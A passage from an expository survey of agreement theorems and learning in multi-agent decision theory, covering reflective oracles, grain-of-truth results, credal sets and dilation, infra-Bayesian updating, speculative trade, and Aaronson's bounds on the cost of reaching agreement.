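This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. If Bob may be playing tit-for-tat, Alice can benefit from cooperating again after a defection, which none of the strategies considered so far ever does. Her best response is then outside the set that Bob considers possible.

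In the game of matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose each cares only about the next round, chooses without randomness, and gives positive probability to the other's actual strategy. After enough rounds, each will predict the other's next move correctly and with near certainty. Alice will then try to match Bob's coin, and Bob will try to avoid matching hers. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them must have given the other's actual strategy probability zero.

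John Nachbar proved an impossibility theorem about this kind of conflict in 1997. Roughly, if the players consider a sufficiently varied set of strategies and can learn to predict every strategy in it, their best responses lie outside the set. Dean Foster and Peyton Young published a related impossibility result in 2001. Leike and colleagues describe such results as lists of properties that no set of strategies with a grain of truth can have all at once. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that still contains the best responses to beliefs about those strategies.

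Computation raises a similar difficulty. If Alice and Bob each predict the other by running the other's program, Alice has to simulate Bob simulating her, and so on without end. As Leike and colleagues observe, a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer by itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a kind suited to programs that predict each other. A program can ask a *reflective oracle* whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program being asked about may use randomness and may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability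 is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Allowing the oracle to answer at random avoids contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, in which case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

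Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that some oracle answers all such questions consistently. Leike and colleagues then defined their class as all environments that a program with access to one such oracle can generate, and established two facts about this class.

- An agent's prior over the whole class, treated as a single forecaster, is itself in the class. An environment can therefore contain agents who reason with such priors.
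- For every environment in the class, a program with access to the oracle can act optimally. Suppose an agent values one action at 0.7 and another at 0.6. It can describe a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If the answer is yes, it takes the first action. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2, and whatever the oracle answers is acceptable.

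Alice then gives positive probability to the environment she faces, which includes Bob, and Bob does the same for his. Leike (2016) explains in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, that an agent of this kind has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other agents of equal power. In matching pennies, the oracle's random answers supply the randomness that the earlier argument excluded. Each player can end up showing heads half the time, and the other player's best forecast is then a 1/2 probability of heads.

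Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They formulate and prove one for known repeated games. If every player's belief about the others is a suitable mixture of all the strategies that a program with the oracle can carry out, play approaches an approximate equilibrium in Kalai and Lehrer's sense. They also correct the 2016 paper's claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

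A grain of truth is not enough if the players do not know which game they are in. In an example from the 2016 paper, Alice repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always shows heads. Alice wins two rounds in three, although she could win every round by always showing heads. She never tries this because her prior makes it very likely that any departure from her sequence is a *trap*, an action with irreversible consequences, in this case a payoff of zero forever. Bob has a similar fear about showing tails. Both forecast the actual play correctly, but neither sees what would happen after a different action. As with the valve, their shared observations do not reveal whether the danger is real.

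Leike and colleagues avoid this with *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. It therefore tries actions that Alice and Bob would avoid. If all the agents do this, the probability that each is within ε of its best response tends to 1, even in an unknown game. But the guarantee compares an agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has fallen into a real trap can satisfy it because it has nothing left to gain.

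### The need for a common oracle

All the agents in these results use the same reflective oracle. This is a substantial assumption, because different reflective oracles can give different answers. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes to this question is consistent, and so is one that always answers no. If Alice uses the first oracle and Bob the second, she is certain that the program will output 1 and he is certain that it will output 0. A strategy that Bob computes with his oracle may then be missing from the class of strategies that Alice considers.

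Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs about one another. They acknowledge that their result makes equilibrium only as natural as the assumption that the players share an oracle. The oracle is somewhat like the common prior in Aumann's theorem, since the agents must share it before they observe anything. Sharing an oracle is a weaker requirement than sharing a prior in one respect, because the agents can still give different weights to the hypotheses in the class. Agents who share no oracle may have to manage without a grain of truth, as infra-Bayesian agents are designed to do.

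No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answers without ever indicating how close they are. The program assigns provisional answers to a finite list of questions and runs the programs those questions refer to for a limited number of steps. It revises any inconsistent answers it finds, then extends the list. Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to agents with more than two possible actions and showed that all their results are limit-computable. Real agents could therefore approximate the construction, but two agents who stopped the program at different times might get different answers, and neither would know whose were better.

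### Agents that predict themselves

The agents described so far have hypotheses about everything except their own choices. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents whose hypotheses also cover their own actions, and call each hypothesis a *universe* because it describes both the agent and its surroundings. Such an agent is uncertain about what it will do, and it can treat its own actions as evidence about similar agents.

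Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an agent. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent who treats the other's choice as fixed gains by defecting, whatever that choice is. An agent who follows *evidential decision theory* takes its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice. It expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Whether this is rational is a separate dispute, and Meulemans and colleagues defend it for agents who are part of the world they predict.

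They argue that such agents need no special assumption to expect others to resemble them. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so a universal prior gives it more weight. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its environment.

The grain of truth condition is harder to meet when agents predict themselves, because each agent's hypotheses must include its own learning as well as everyone else's. Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to obtain a class of hypotheses that contains every computable universe. Each agent's forecasts of its own actions and observations then converge to the true probabilities. The agents' behaviour approaches a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs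 about how its choices are correlated with those of others. The agents may still be wrong about those correlations for actions they never take, so two of them could correctly forecast everything that happens and still disagree about what would have happened if they had acted differently.

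## Agents who hold sets of probabilities, from 1993

Every agent so far has had an exact probability for each event, even for events she knew almost nothing about. An agent can instead hold a *credal set*, the set of probability distributions she is unwilling to rule out. *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) describes two investors waiting for a firm's rating, from 1 (the best) to 4. The investors agree that a good rating (1 or 2) has probability 1/2, but they have no idea how the probability divides between 1 and 2, or between 3 and 4. Their credal set contains every distribution that gives the good ratings a total probability of 1/2.

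Suppose one investor learns that the rating is not 4. Under *full Bayesian updating*, she applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in her set. Her probability for a good rating becomes 0.5/(0.5 + p), where p is the prior probability of a 3. Since p can be anything from 0 to 0.5, her new probabilities range from 1/2 to 1. Under *maximum-likelihood updating*, she keeps only the distributions that gave her observation the highest probability. Those distributions made a 4 impossible, and they all give a good rating probability 1/2.

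She chooses using a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatized in 1989, judging each option by its lowest expected payoff over the set. This *worst-case choice* makes hedging valuable. In another of Kajii and Ui's examples, a player knows nothing about which of two states holds. One action pays 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third pays 1 in both. She values the first two actions at 0, so she prefers the third. But if she can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two, she expects 5 in either state.

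### How evidence can widen a range

Let X be a fair coin and Y a separate coin that lands heads with an unknown probability q, anywhere from 0 to 1. Alice and Bob have the same credal set, with one distribution for each q. Alice learns only whether the two coins land the same way, and Bob learns nothing.

| X | Y | Probability | What Alice learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | q/2 | they match |
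| heads | tails | (1 − q)/2 | they differ |
| tails | heads | q/2 | they differ |
| tails | tails | (1 − q)/2 | they match |

The coins match with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, whatever q is. If they match, the probability that X landed heads is (q/2)/(1/2) = q. If they differ, it is 1 − q. Alice started with a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads, but learning whether the coins match widens it to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever result she sees. Bob stays at 1/2. Each agent's opinion is the same in every world, so it is common knowledge that they disagree.

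This is *dilation*, which Seidenfeld and Wasserman study in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). It happens here because a match favours whichever side Y is biased toward, and Alice doesn't know which side that is. Before she looks, a ticket that pays 1 if X lands heads is worth 0.50 to her, but she knows that after either reading she would sell it for 0.10, so she might even pay not to be told the reading.

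Aumann's proof fails at the addition step. Alice's range is the same in both of her cells, but a single distribution can give heads different probabilities in the two. The distribution with q = 0.9 gives heads 0.9 after a match and 0.1 after a mismatch. These average to 1/2, as they do for every other distribution. So the range given both cells together can be narrower than the range in each, and full Bayesian updating violates the union condition of Cave and Bacharach.

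Averaging still shows that Alice's and Bob's ranges have at least one number in common if they start from the same set. Within the event M that is common knowledge, each distribution's probability is an average of the probabilities it gives in Alice's cells, so it lies between the ends of her range. It lies between the ends of Bob's range for the same reason. Kajii and Ui proved that the ranges overlap for agents with a common credal set whose posteriors form closed intervals. In the coin example, the shared number is 1/2.

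*Agreeing to Disagree with Multiple Priors* (Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva, 2010) shows that the agents need not have the same set. It is enough that their sets overlap and that each is closed and connected, meaning roughly that it includes its own boundary and comes in one piece. The paper also gives a counterexample for sets in separate pieces, which amounts to the coin example with Y known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, so that q can only be 0 or 1. Alice's possible probabilities for heads are then 0 and 1, while Bob's only probability is 1/2, so they have no opinion in common.

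### When the ranges must be equal

Overlapping ranges are a weak kind of agreement, since a range from 0 to 1 overlaps with any other. In 2018, Jiji Zhang, Hailin Liu and Seidenfeld found a condition for full agreement, the absence of dilation. Without dilation, two agents who share a set of priors and update every member cannot have common knowledge that their lowest or highest probabilities for an event differ.

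This follows from the same averaging. The range given M lies inside both Alice's range and Bob's, so if their ranges differ, at least one agent's range is wider than the range given M. That agent's range is equally wide in all of the agent's cells, so the evidence has widened it whatever the agent observed, which is dilation.

Dilation can also occur when the agents are only partly ignorant about the coins. Suppose Alice and Bob give 80 percent of their weight to the hypothesis that two coins are fair and independent, and leave open how the remaining 20 percent is distributed over the four outcomes. Bob, who sees neither coin, gives a match a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Alice sees that the first coin landed heads. Her probability of a match is lowest if the remaining 20 percent is all on heads followed by tails, which then has probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, against 0.2 for two heads. Her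 lowest probability is therefore 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and her highest is 2/3. She would have the same range if she had seen tails, so their disagreement is again common knowledge.

Some other sets do not have this problem. A *density ratio class* starts from one reference distribution and includes every distribution whose odds between any two worlds differ from the reference odds by at most some factor. If the factor is 2, then whatever an agent learns, her highest odds for an event are twice the updated reference odds and her lowest are half of them. If Alice's and Bob's ranges are common knowledge, so are the reference posteriors that determine them. Aumann's theorem makes those posteriors equal, so the ranges are equal too. With two fair coins as the reference, both agents give a match a probability range of 1/3 to 2/3, whatever Alice sees. Zhang, Liu and Seidenfeld use this class to illustrate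 their theorem.

They also consider agents who refuse to update on evidence that would dilate their set of probabilities. In the first coin example, Alice would then stay at 1/2 and agree with Bob. But she should remember the reading, because if it was a match and she later learns that Y landed heads, she can infer that X did too.

Dominiak and Lefort (2015), in *"Agreeing to disagree" type results under ambiguity*, reach a related condition for agents whose beliefs are *capacities*. A capacity gives each event a weight, but the weights of two exclusive events need not add up to the weight of their union. Giving each event its lowest probability in a credal set produces a capacity. Dominiak and Lefort show that agents cannot disagree about decisions that are common knowledge if every cell of their partitions is *unambiguous* in Klaus Nehring's sense. An event is unambiguous if the weight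 of every other event is the sum of the weights of its parts inside and outside the unambiguous event. "The coins match" fails this test, even though its probability is exactly 1/2. The lowest probability of heads is 1/2, but the lowest probabilities of heads with a match and heads with a mismatch are both 0. When the cells pass the test, one can add up an agent's weights over her cells, as in Aumann's proof.

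Dominiak and Lefort also prove a partial converse. Agents who can never disagree about the expected values of their options must have partitions of this kind, but agents who can never disagree about the capacities themselves need not. In an earlier paper, *Agreement theorem for neo-additive beliefs* (2013), they study capacities that mix a single probability distribution with a fixed amount of optimism and pessimism. For bets with two outcomes, they identify exactly which update rules prevent agents with a common capacity of this kind from agreeing to disagree. They also show that no such result is possible for more general choices.

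### Keeping only the best explanations

Maximum-likelihood updating avoids some dilation because it discards most of the set. But Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva show that it can produce disagreements that full updating would not. In one of their examples, a number comes from one of three lists, {1,2,3}, {4,6,8} or {5,7,9}. The numbers within each list are equally likely, and the agents' common credal set includes every way of dividing the probability among the lists. Every prior gives probability 2/3 to the event that the number is 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 or 9, because the event includes two of the three numbers on each list.

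Alice learns whether the number is on the first list, and her posterior stays at 2/3. Bob learns which of the cells {1,6,8}, {2,3,5} and {4,7,9} contains it. If he sees {1,6,8}, the second list explains this best, because it contains two of the three numbers. He keeps only the prior that is certain of the second list, rules out 1, and becomes certain of the event. He settles on the first list if he sees {2,3,5} and on the third if he sees {4,7,9}, and again becomes certain of the event. So Bob is certain of the event in every world, including the three in which it is false, and this is common knowledge.

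Bob keeps a different prior in each of his cells, so one can't add the cells up under any single distribution. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva recover an agreement theorem by assuming that the sets of priors are closed and convex, and that it is common knowledge which priors each agent has kept. If the two agents have kept at least one prior in common, their posteriors overlap. These assumptions are demanding for agents who learn different things, since each agent's evidence determines which priors she keeps.

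### Disagreement without a bet

A common prior rules out bets that both sides expect to win. Overlapping sets of probabilities have a similar effect for agents who judge a bet by its worst case. Suppose the coins match. If Alice has no stake in X, she will not pay anything for a ticket on heads, and she will not issue one for less than 1. Bob would buy or issue one at about 0.50, so they cannot trade, even though their disagreement about X is public.

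If Alice already owns the ticket, however, she values it at 0 after either reading and sells it to Bob for 0.10, and he expects to make 0.40. Kajii and Ui (2007), in *Interim Efficient Allocations under Uncertainty*, therefore study which trades the agents' holdings leave open once private information has arrived. They found an exact condition for agents who trade only if they gain under every distribution in their sets, a rule due to Truman Bewley, but only a sufficient condition for worst-case agents.

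Comparing ranges one event at a time can also miss a disagreement. Suppose there are three worlds. Alice gives each a probability of 1/3, and Bob's set consists of the mixtures of (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6, 0). For each event, Bob's range includes Alice's probability, so they have no bet on a single event that both would accept. But Bob's set does not contain Alice's distribution, and they can still find a trade that both would accept. If Bob pays Alice 12 in world 1 and 2 in world 3, and she pays him 10 in world 2, she expects to gain 1.33 and he expects to gain at least 1.20. Kajii and Ui (2004), in *Agreeable Bets with Multiple Priors*, examine when such agents have an acceptable bet on a single event. This is a stronger condition than having some acceptable trade, but the two are equivalent when each agent has only one distribution.

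### Sets of priors and shared data

The agents may instead watch the same observations, as in the 1962 merging theorem. In 1990 Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld extended that theorem to sets. If a set consists of all mixtures of finitely many mutually absolutely continuous priors, each pair of those original priors merges. After any data, the posterior of a mixture is a mixture of the original posteriors, so no two members of the set can be further apart than the furthest pair of originals. The set therefore shrinks toward a single forecast, and two agents who choose different priors from it, or hold different parts of it, end up agreeing.

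Schervish and Seidenfeld show that for infinite sets, the result depends on the sense in which the set is compact. The coin priors used earlier illustrate this. If the set contains all priors from Beta(1,1) to Beta(9,1), their forecasts of heads differ by less than 0.04 after 50 heads in 100 tosses. But if the set contains Beta(s,1) for every positive s, some priors favor heads so strongly that 100 tosses barely change their forecasts. The forecasts then range from about 0.495 to 1, and the range still extends to 1 after any number of tosses. Any two members of this set merge eventually, but there is no time by which all of them have nearly merged.

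The credal set for coin Y is worse still, because each distribution in it puts probability 1 on a single bias, and no data can change that. Under full Bayesian updating, Alice could watch Y land heads half the time in a million tosses and still keep the distribution that puts probability 1 on a bias of 0.01. If she had instead held the priors from Beta(1,1) to Beta(9,1) for Y's bias, then after the first 100 tosses, learning that the next toss of Y matched X would lead her to give heads on X a probability between 0.500 and 0.536, rather than anything from 0 to 1.

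In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen point out that dilation and merging, which are often treated as opposites, concern different quantities. Dilation concerns the range of probabilities for one event, while merging concerns the largest gap between two distributions across all events. Suppose q lies between 0.1 and 0.9. When Alice learns that the coins match, her probability for heads on X widens from 1/2 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. But the largest gap between any two distributions in her set was already 0.8, because they disagreed that much about Y, and it stays at 0.8. Stewart and Nielsen call an unavoidable increase in this largest gap *distention*, and they find that dilation and distention can each occur without the other.

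### Payoffs in worlds that did not happen

Alice is willing to sell for 0.10 a ticket she had valued at 0.50, which suggests that something is wrong with how she updates. Halevy (1998), in *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information*, traces the difficulty to an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether the bet is on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both preferences, but they do fit an agent who holds a set of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case.

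Now someone draws a ball from each urn and announces only that the colours differ. Betting on red from the first urn is now the same as betting on black from the second. If an agent with Ellsberg's preferences now prefers to bet on red from the second urn, she has reversed her preference about red. If she prefers red from the first, she has reversed her preference about black, and if she is indifferent, she has changed both. Yet the bets she is comparing pay the same in every world the announcement ruled out, so she seems to have no reason to change her mind. She can avoid changing it only if her choice now depends on what she would have received in those worlds.

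Infra-Bayesian agents keep track of this. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced them in 2020, partly to handle environments too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe fully. For example, an agent can use a credal set to specify that every second observation is a 0 while leaving the others open, and the set is correct as long as that pattern holds. A Bayesian would also need a hypothesis about the other observations.

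Their generalised credal set is called an *infradistribution*. Each member is a pair (m, b). The first part, m, gives weights to the worlds, which need not add up to one. The second, b, is a constant that records payoff already accounted for elsewhere. The value of a payoff f is its worst case over the pairs:

V(f) = min over (m, b) of [ expected payoff of f under the weights m + b ]

The set must be closed and convex, and its values must be scaled so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. An ordinary credal set corresponds to pairs in which the weights add up to 1 and b is 0.

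When the agent learns that the world lies in an event L, she removes the weights of the worlds outside L. But she adds to b whatever those weights would have earned there under her plan, which we can write as a payoff g. Finally she rescales the values so that sure payoffs of 0 and 1 are again worth 0 and 1. If V(f, g) is the prior worst-case value of getting f inside L and g outside it, the new value of f is

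V(f | L) = [ V(f, g) − V(0, g) ] / [ V(1, g) − V(0, g) ]

In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler studied update rules of this kind, in which the agent evaluates her options as if she would receive a fixed payoff in the worlds her observation ruled out. If that payoff is the best possible, the worst case comes from distributions that made her observation likely, and for a large class of credal sets the rule is the same as maximum-likelihood updating.

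In the coin example, suppose Alice owns a ticket on heads and has learned that the coins match. For each q, the ticket earns q/2 in the worlds that remain and would have earned (1 − q)/2 in the worlds she has ruled out. The sum is 1/2 for every q, so the ticket's worst-case value before rescaling is still what it was at the start. If she sold it for 0.10 after a match, her plan would be worth 0.10 × 1/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is only 0.05 if q is 1. She therefore keeps the ticket, as she would have planned at the start.

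The update makes Alice consistent, but it does not give her Bob's opinion of the coin. The table lists the rescaled values after a match, which depend on what she would have held if the coins had differed.

| Alice's holding if the coins had differed | Value of a ticket on heads | Value of a ticket on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A ticket on heads | 1 | 0 |
| A ticket on tails | 0 | 1 |

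Bob values each ticket at 1/2. If Alice has nothing at stake in the ruled-out worlds, her lowest probabilities are the same as under full updating, and the dilation remains. If she would have held a ticket on heads in those worlds, she now treats heads as though it were certain. She would refuse even 0.90 for her ticket, because 0.90 × 1/2 + (1 − q)/2 falls to 0.45 when q is 1. She values the ticket this highly because it protects her plan against not knowing q, not because she is convinced that X landed heads. The rescaled numbers depend on stakes as well as beliefs, so two agents with the same evidence and the same infradistribution can have different numbers.

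### Whether consistent agents still trade

Perhaps two infra-Bayesian agents agree in a more practical sense, by never making a bet that both expect to win. Halevy (2004), in *The possibility of speculative trade between dynamically consistent agents*, provides a test of this, although he does not discuss infradistributions. His agents are *dynamically consistent*, meaning their preferences after learning something conform to the ones they had before. Like infra-Bayesian agents, they achieve this by considering what their existing contract would have paid in the worlds they have ruled out.

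In Halevy's example there are two worlds. Alice will learn which one is actual, and Bob will not. They have a contract b and could replace it with another contract, a. Alice most prefers to have a in exactly one world, no matter which, and she prefers b in both worlds to a in both. Bob prefers a in both to b in both, and he likes the mixed arrangements least. At the start, no alternative to b in both worlds is better for both of them. But when Alice learns that the first world is actual, she compares b in both worlds with a in the first and b in the second, and she wants to switch. The same happens if she learns that the second world is actual. It is therefore common knowledge that both want to replace b with a, although Alice preferred b in both worlds to a in both before she learned anything.

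Halevy proves that dynamic consistency rules out such trades only when combined with a further condition, *conditional decomposability*. If an agent would switch in each of several cells, she must also be willing to switch in all of them together. This resembles the union condition, and worst-case agents can violate it. Suppose Alice has a ticket on Y landing heads, Bob has one on Y landing tails, and Alice can pay Bob 0.10 to swap. Her own ticket has a worst-case value of 0, and a plan always to swap is worth −0.10. But a plan to swap only if the coins match and a plan to swap only if they differ are each worth 0.45, because each pays half the time whatever q is. So she wants to swap after either reading. Bob accepts because the fee raises his worst case from 0 to 0.10.

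This trade is possible partly because the agents started with a poor arrangement. If each had taken half of each ticket, both would have been guaranteed 1/2. Halevy assumes that the original contract is *efficient*, meaning that no available alternative is better for both agents. If worst-case agents can write any contract in money, this assumption rules out the trade.

To see why, take the distributions in Alice's set that give her existing contract its lowest expected payoff, and do the same for Bob. If these two groups had no distribution in common, a flat surface would separate them, as in Samet's proof about common priors. A small enough bet with payoffs given by that surface would then benefit both agents, so the contract would not be efficient. So at an efficient contract, some distribution P* is a worst case for both.

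Now suppose it is common knowledge that both want to make a further trade. The trade raises the worst-case value of Alice's plan in each of her cells, so her expected gain under P* must be positive in each of them. The same holds for Bob in each of his cells. P* then acts as a common prior, which rules out a trade that both expect to gain from.

This argument does not apply to Halevy's two examples, for different reasons. In the 2004 paper, the agents can choose among only four contracts, so they cannot make the small bets that the argument needs. In the 1998 paper's numerical example with Ellsberg's urns, Alice values a sure 100 at 100, switching after only one of the two readings at 102.5, and switching after both at 87.5. A worst-case agent could not have these values, so Alice must weigh uncertainty in some other way. For a worst-case agent, each switch would have to gain at least 2.5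 under every distribution in her set, so making both would gain at least 5.

Infra-Bayesian agents who have already made every mutually beneficial contract will therefore not speculate against each other. Their beliefs can still differ, but they share one distribution that is unfavourable to both, and it depends on their contracts as well as their evidence. This consistency has a drawback, as Halevy acknowledges, because Alice must let her choice depend on worlds she knows are not actual, and many people find it natural to ignore those.

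### Guarantees about payoffs

The learning results for infra-Bayesian agents are *regret bounds*. Regret is how far an agent's total reward falls short of what she could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. When each hypothesis is a credal set, the guarantee is the best worst case over that set. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

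In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studies an agent who chooses repeatedly among several options. Each option has a fixed but unknown credal set over outcomes, and each round, an adversary picks a distribution from the chosen option's set. Kosoy gives an algorithm for some natural classes of hypotheses and proves an upper bound on its regret. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy extend this to a much wider range of problems, including some in which the agent's actions change the state of her environment. They let the adversary respond to everything that has happened so far, and determine for which classes of hypotheses an agent can keep regret below the number of rounds raised to some power less than one.

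An agent can meet these bounds without finding out which hypothesis is true if the same action is best under several of them. Suppose a light flashes green or red on each round. Under the narrow hypothesis, an adversary chooses a probability of green between 0.5 and 0.7 for each flash. Under the wide hypothesis, the adversary can choose anything between 0.5 and 1. Alice favours the narrow hypothesis and Bob the wide one, and both can pay 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if the flash is green. Both hypotheses guarantee an expected profit of at least 0.05, so Alice and Bob both buy on every round and neither has any regret. If 60 percent of the flashes are green, the data fit both hypotheses, and Alice's lowest probability for red can stay at 0.3 while Bob's stays at 0.

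A different bet could force Bob to learn. If the only tickets on sale are for red at 0.25, buying guarantees a profit of 0.05 per round under the narrow hypothesis, while under the wide one Bob should not buy. If Bob has a regret bound that covers the narrow hypothesis and that hypothesis is true, he must eventually earn nearly 0.05 per round, so he has to start buying on most rounds. The bound removes only the disagreements that would keep costing him money. Agents with different goals could therefore meet their bounds while learning different things from the same observations.

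No agreement theorem for infradistributions appears to have been published, either for agents with common knowledge of each other's opinions or for agents who share their data. Such a theorem would first need a definition of what it means for two infra-Bayesian agents to have the same belief, since the updated values depend on each agent's payoffs in the worlds that agent has ruled out. The closest existing work is Kosoy's unproved conjecture about infra-Bayesian agents whose hypotheses describe the universe as a whole.

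## The cost of reaching agreement, from 2004

Agents with a common prior and exact probabilities will agree if they keep stating their posteriors, but the dialogue theorem of 1982 puts no useful limit on how long this takes. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004), Aaronson found that a moderate number of messages is enough if the agents accept a small gap between their estimates and a small chance of failure. He had expected agreement to take long enough to explain why even honest, rational people disagree.

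### A limit on the number of messages

Suppose Alice and Bob want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of an event, and take turns stating their current expected values. They *(ε, δ)-agree* if, under their common prior, the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. Aaronson proved that they reach this point after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages. The number of possible worlds does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same whether each agent knows ten facts or ten billion.

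The proof follows the average square of the agents' estimates. Suppose Alice states the estimate a, and Bob takes it into account and arrives at b. Over all the worlds in which Alice would have said a, the average of b is a, because both numbers come from averaging the same quantity over the same worlds. It follows that

average of b² − average of a² = average of (b − a)²

For example, suppose Alice says 0.5, and Bob is then equally likely to arrive at 0.4 or 0.6. The average square of the estimate rises from 0.25 to (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 0.26. The increase of 0.01 is the square of the 0.1 gap between Alice's estimate and Bob's.

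Until the agents (ε, δ)-agree, b differs from a by more than ε with probability greater than δ. Bob's average square then exceeds Alice's by more than δε². When he replies, her new average square exceeds his by more than δε², and so on. Since no estimate can exceed 1, neither can an average square, so it can rise by this much at most 1/(δε²) times. With ε = δ = 0.1, each message adds more than 0.001.

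In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance. The same averaging implies that when Alice tells Bob her estimate, she should expect his new one to be 90 percent on average, though it might be 85 or 95. She can't predict whether it will be higher or lower than hers. In his later talk, Aaronson says that hardly any disagreement in history has looked like this.

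The agents don't need to send exact estimates, whose digits could carry a great deal of information. Aaronson imagines an onlooker, Charlie, who has the same prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate. Each says only whether their own estimate is more than ε/4 above his, more than ε/4 below it, or neither. Each message takes two bits, and the number of messages needed is still of order 1/(δε²), although the constant in the proof is much larger.

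Alice and Bob can approximately agree on a quantity by exchanging far fewer bits than they would need to share all their evidence, because their estimates only have to be close to each other, not to the true value. If each has n bits of evidence, they may need to exchange 2n bits to agree exactly. For a randomly chosen quantity, they would need about n bits just to estimate its true value to within 0.1.

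Agents can sometimes agree faster than by stating their expected values in turn. Aaronson constructed cases in which that method takes nearly 1/ε² messages, because each fact that Alice reveals settles one disagreement and creates another. In some of these cases, one short message from each agent, with random noise added, would have been enough. For protocols in general, he could prove only that some problems require about log(1/ε) bits from each agent. For example, if each agent has a long number and they want to estimate the sum, each needs the other's leading digits.

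The result extends to N agents who can talk only to their neighbours in a network. The number of messages is then of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of steps between any two agents.

All these guarantees depend on the common prior describing the world well, since δ is a probability under that prior. If the agents considered the actual world extremely improbable, their beliefs may still differ widely after 1,000 messages.

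### The cost of computing the messages

To state her exact expected value, Alice has to average over every world she still considers possible. If a world has 10,000 yes-or-no features, there may be 2^10,000 such worlds. Aaronson therefore considers agents who can only evaluate the quantity in a given world and draw random worlds from either agent's initial cells.

Alice can estimate her own expected value by sampling worlds. To interpret Bob's reply, she has to know how likely he was to give it in each sampled world, so she samples worlds that Bob would consider possible there, then worlds that she would consider possible in those, and so on. This produces a tree with one level for every message. If her estimate is close to the boundary between two messages, a tiny sampling error could make her send the wrong one. Both agents therefore add random noise to their messages, which at most doubles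 the limit on the number of messages.

Aaronson requires these agents to be almost indistinguishable from ideal Bayesians who add the same noise, even to a referee who knows the actual world, reads the whole conversation and has unlimited computing power.

The number of samples needed to meet this standard does not depend on how many worlds there are, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for ε = δ = 1/2, it exceeds 2^36,864. For ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent is about two million times as large.

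Much of this computation is needed because the agents can't sample directly from the worlds that fit the conversation so far. They have to sample from their initial cells, and most of those worlds are nearly irrelevant. Aaronson expects real agents to need less computation, and he does not prove that this much is necessary. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that the common prior is the assumption to doubt. The limit on messages supports this conclusion better than the computational result does, because an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the number of worlds can still be far more than any agent could carry out.

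### Calibration in place of a common prior

A forecaster is *calibrated* if her probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on 70 percent of the days when she gives rain a 70 percent chance. Anyone with a record of her forecasts and the outcomes can check this without knowing her prior or how she reasons. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both the common prior and full Bayesian reasoning with conditions of this kind.

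In the paper's example, a doctor and a predictive model assess one patient a day for the same condition. The model has data on far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor can observe things that are hard to record, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the model gives a probability, the doctor replies with hers, and they alternate until two successive probabilities differ by at most ε. They then learn whether the patient had the condition before assessing the next one.

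The protocol requires *conversation calibration*. For any round, take all the days on which the conversation got that far, the speaker said v, and the other party had just said v′. On those days,

sum of (v − y) = 0

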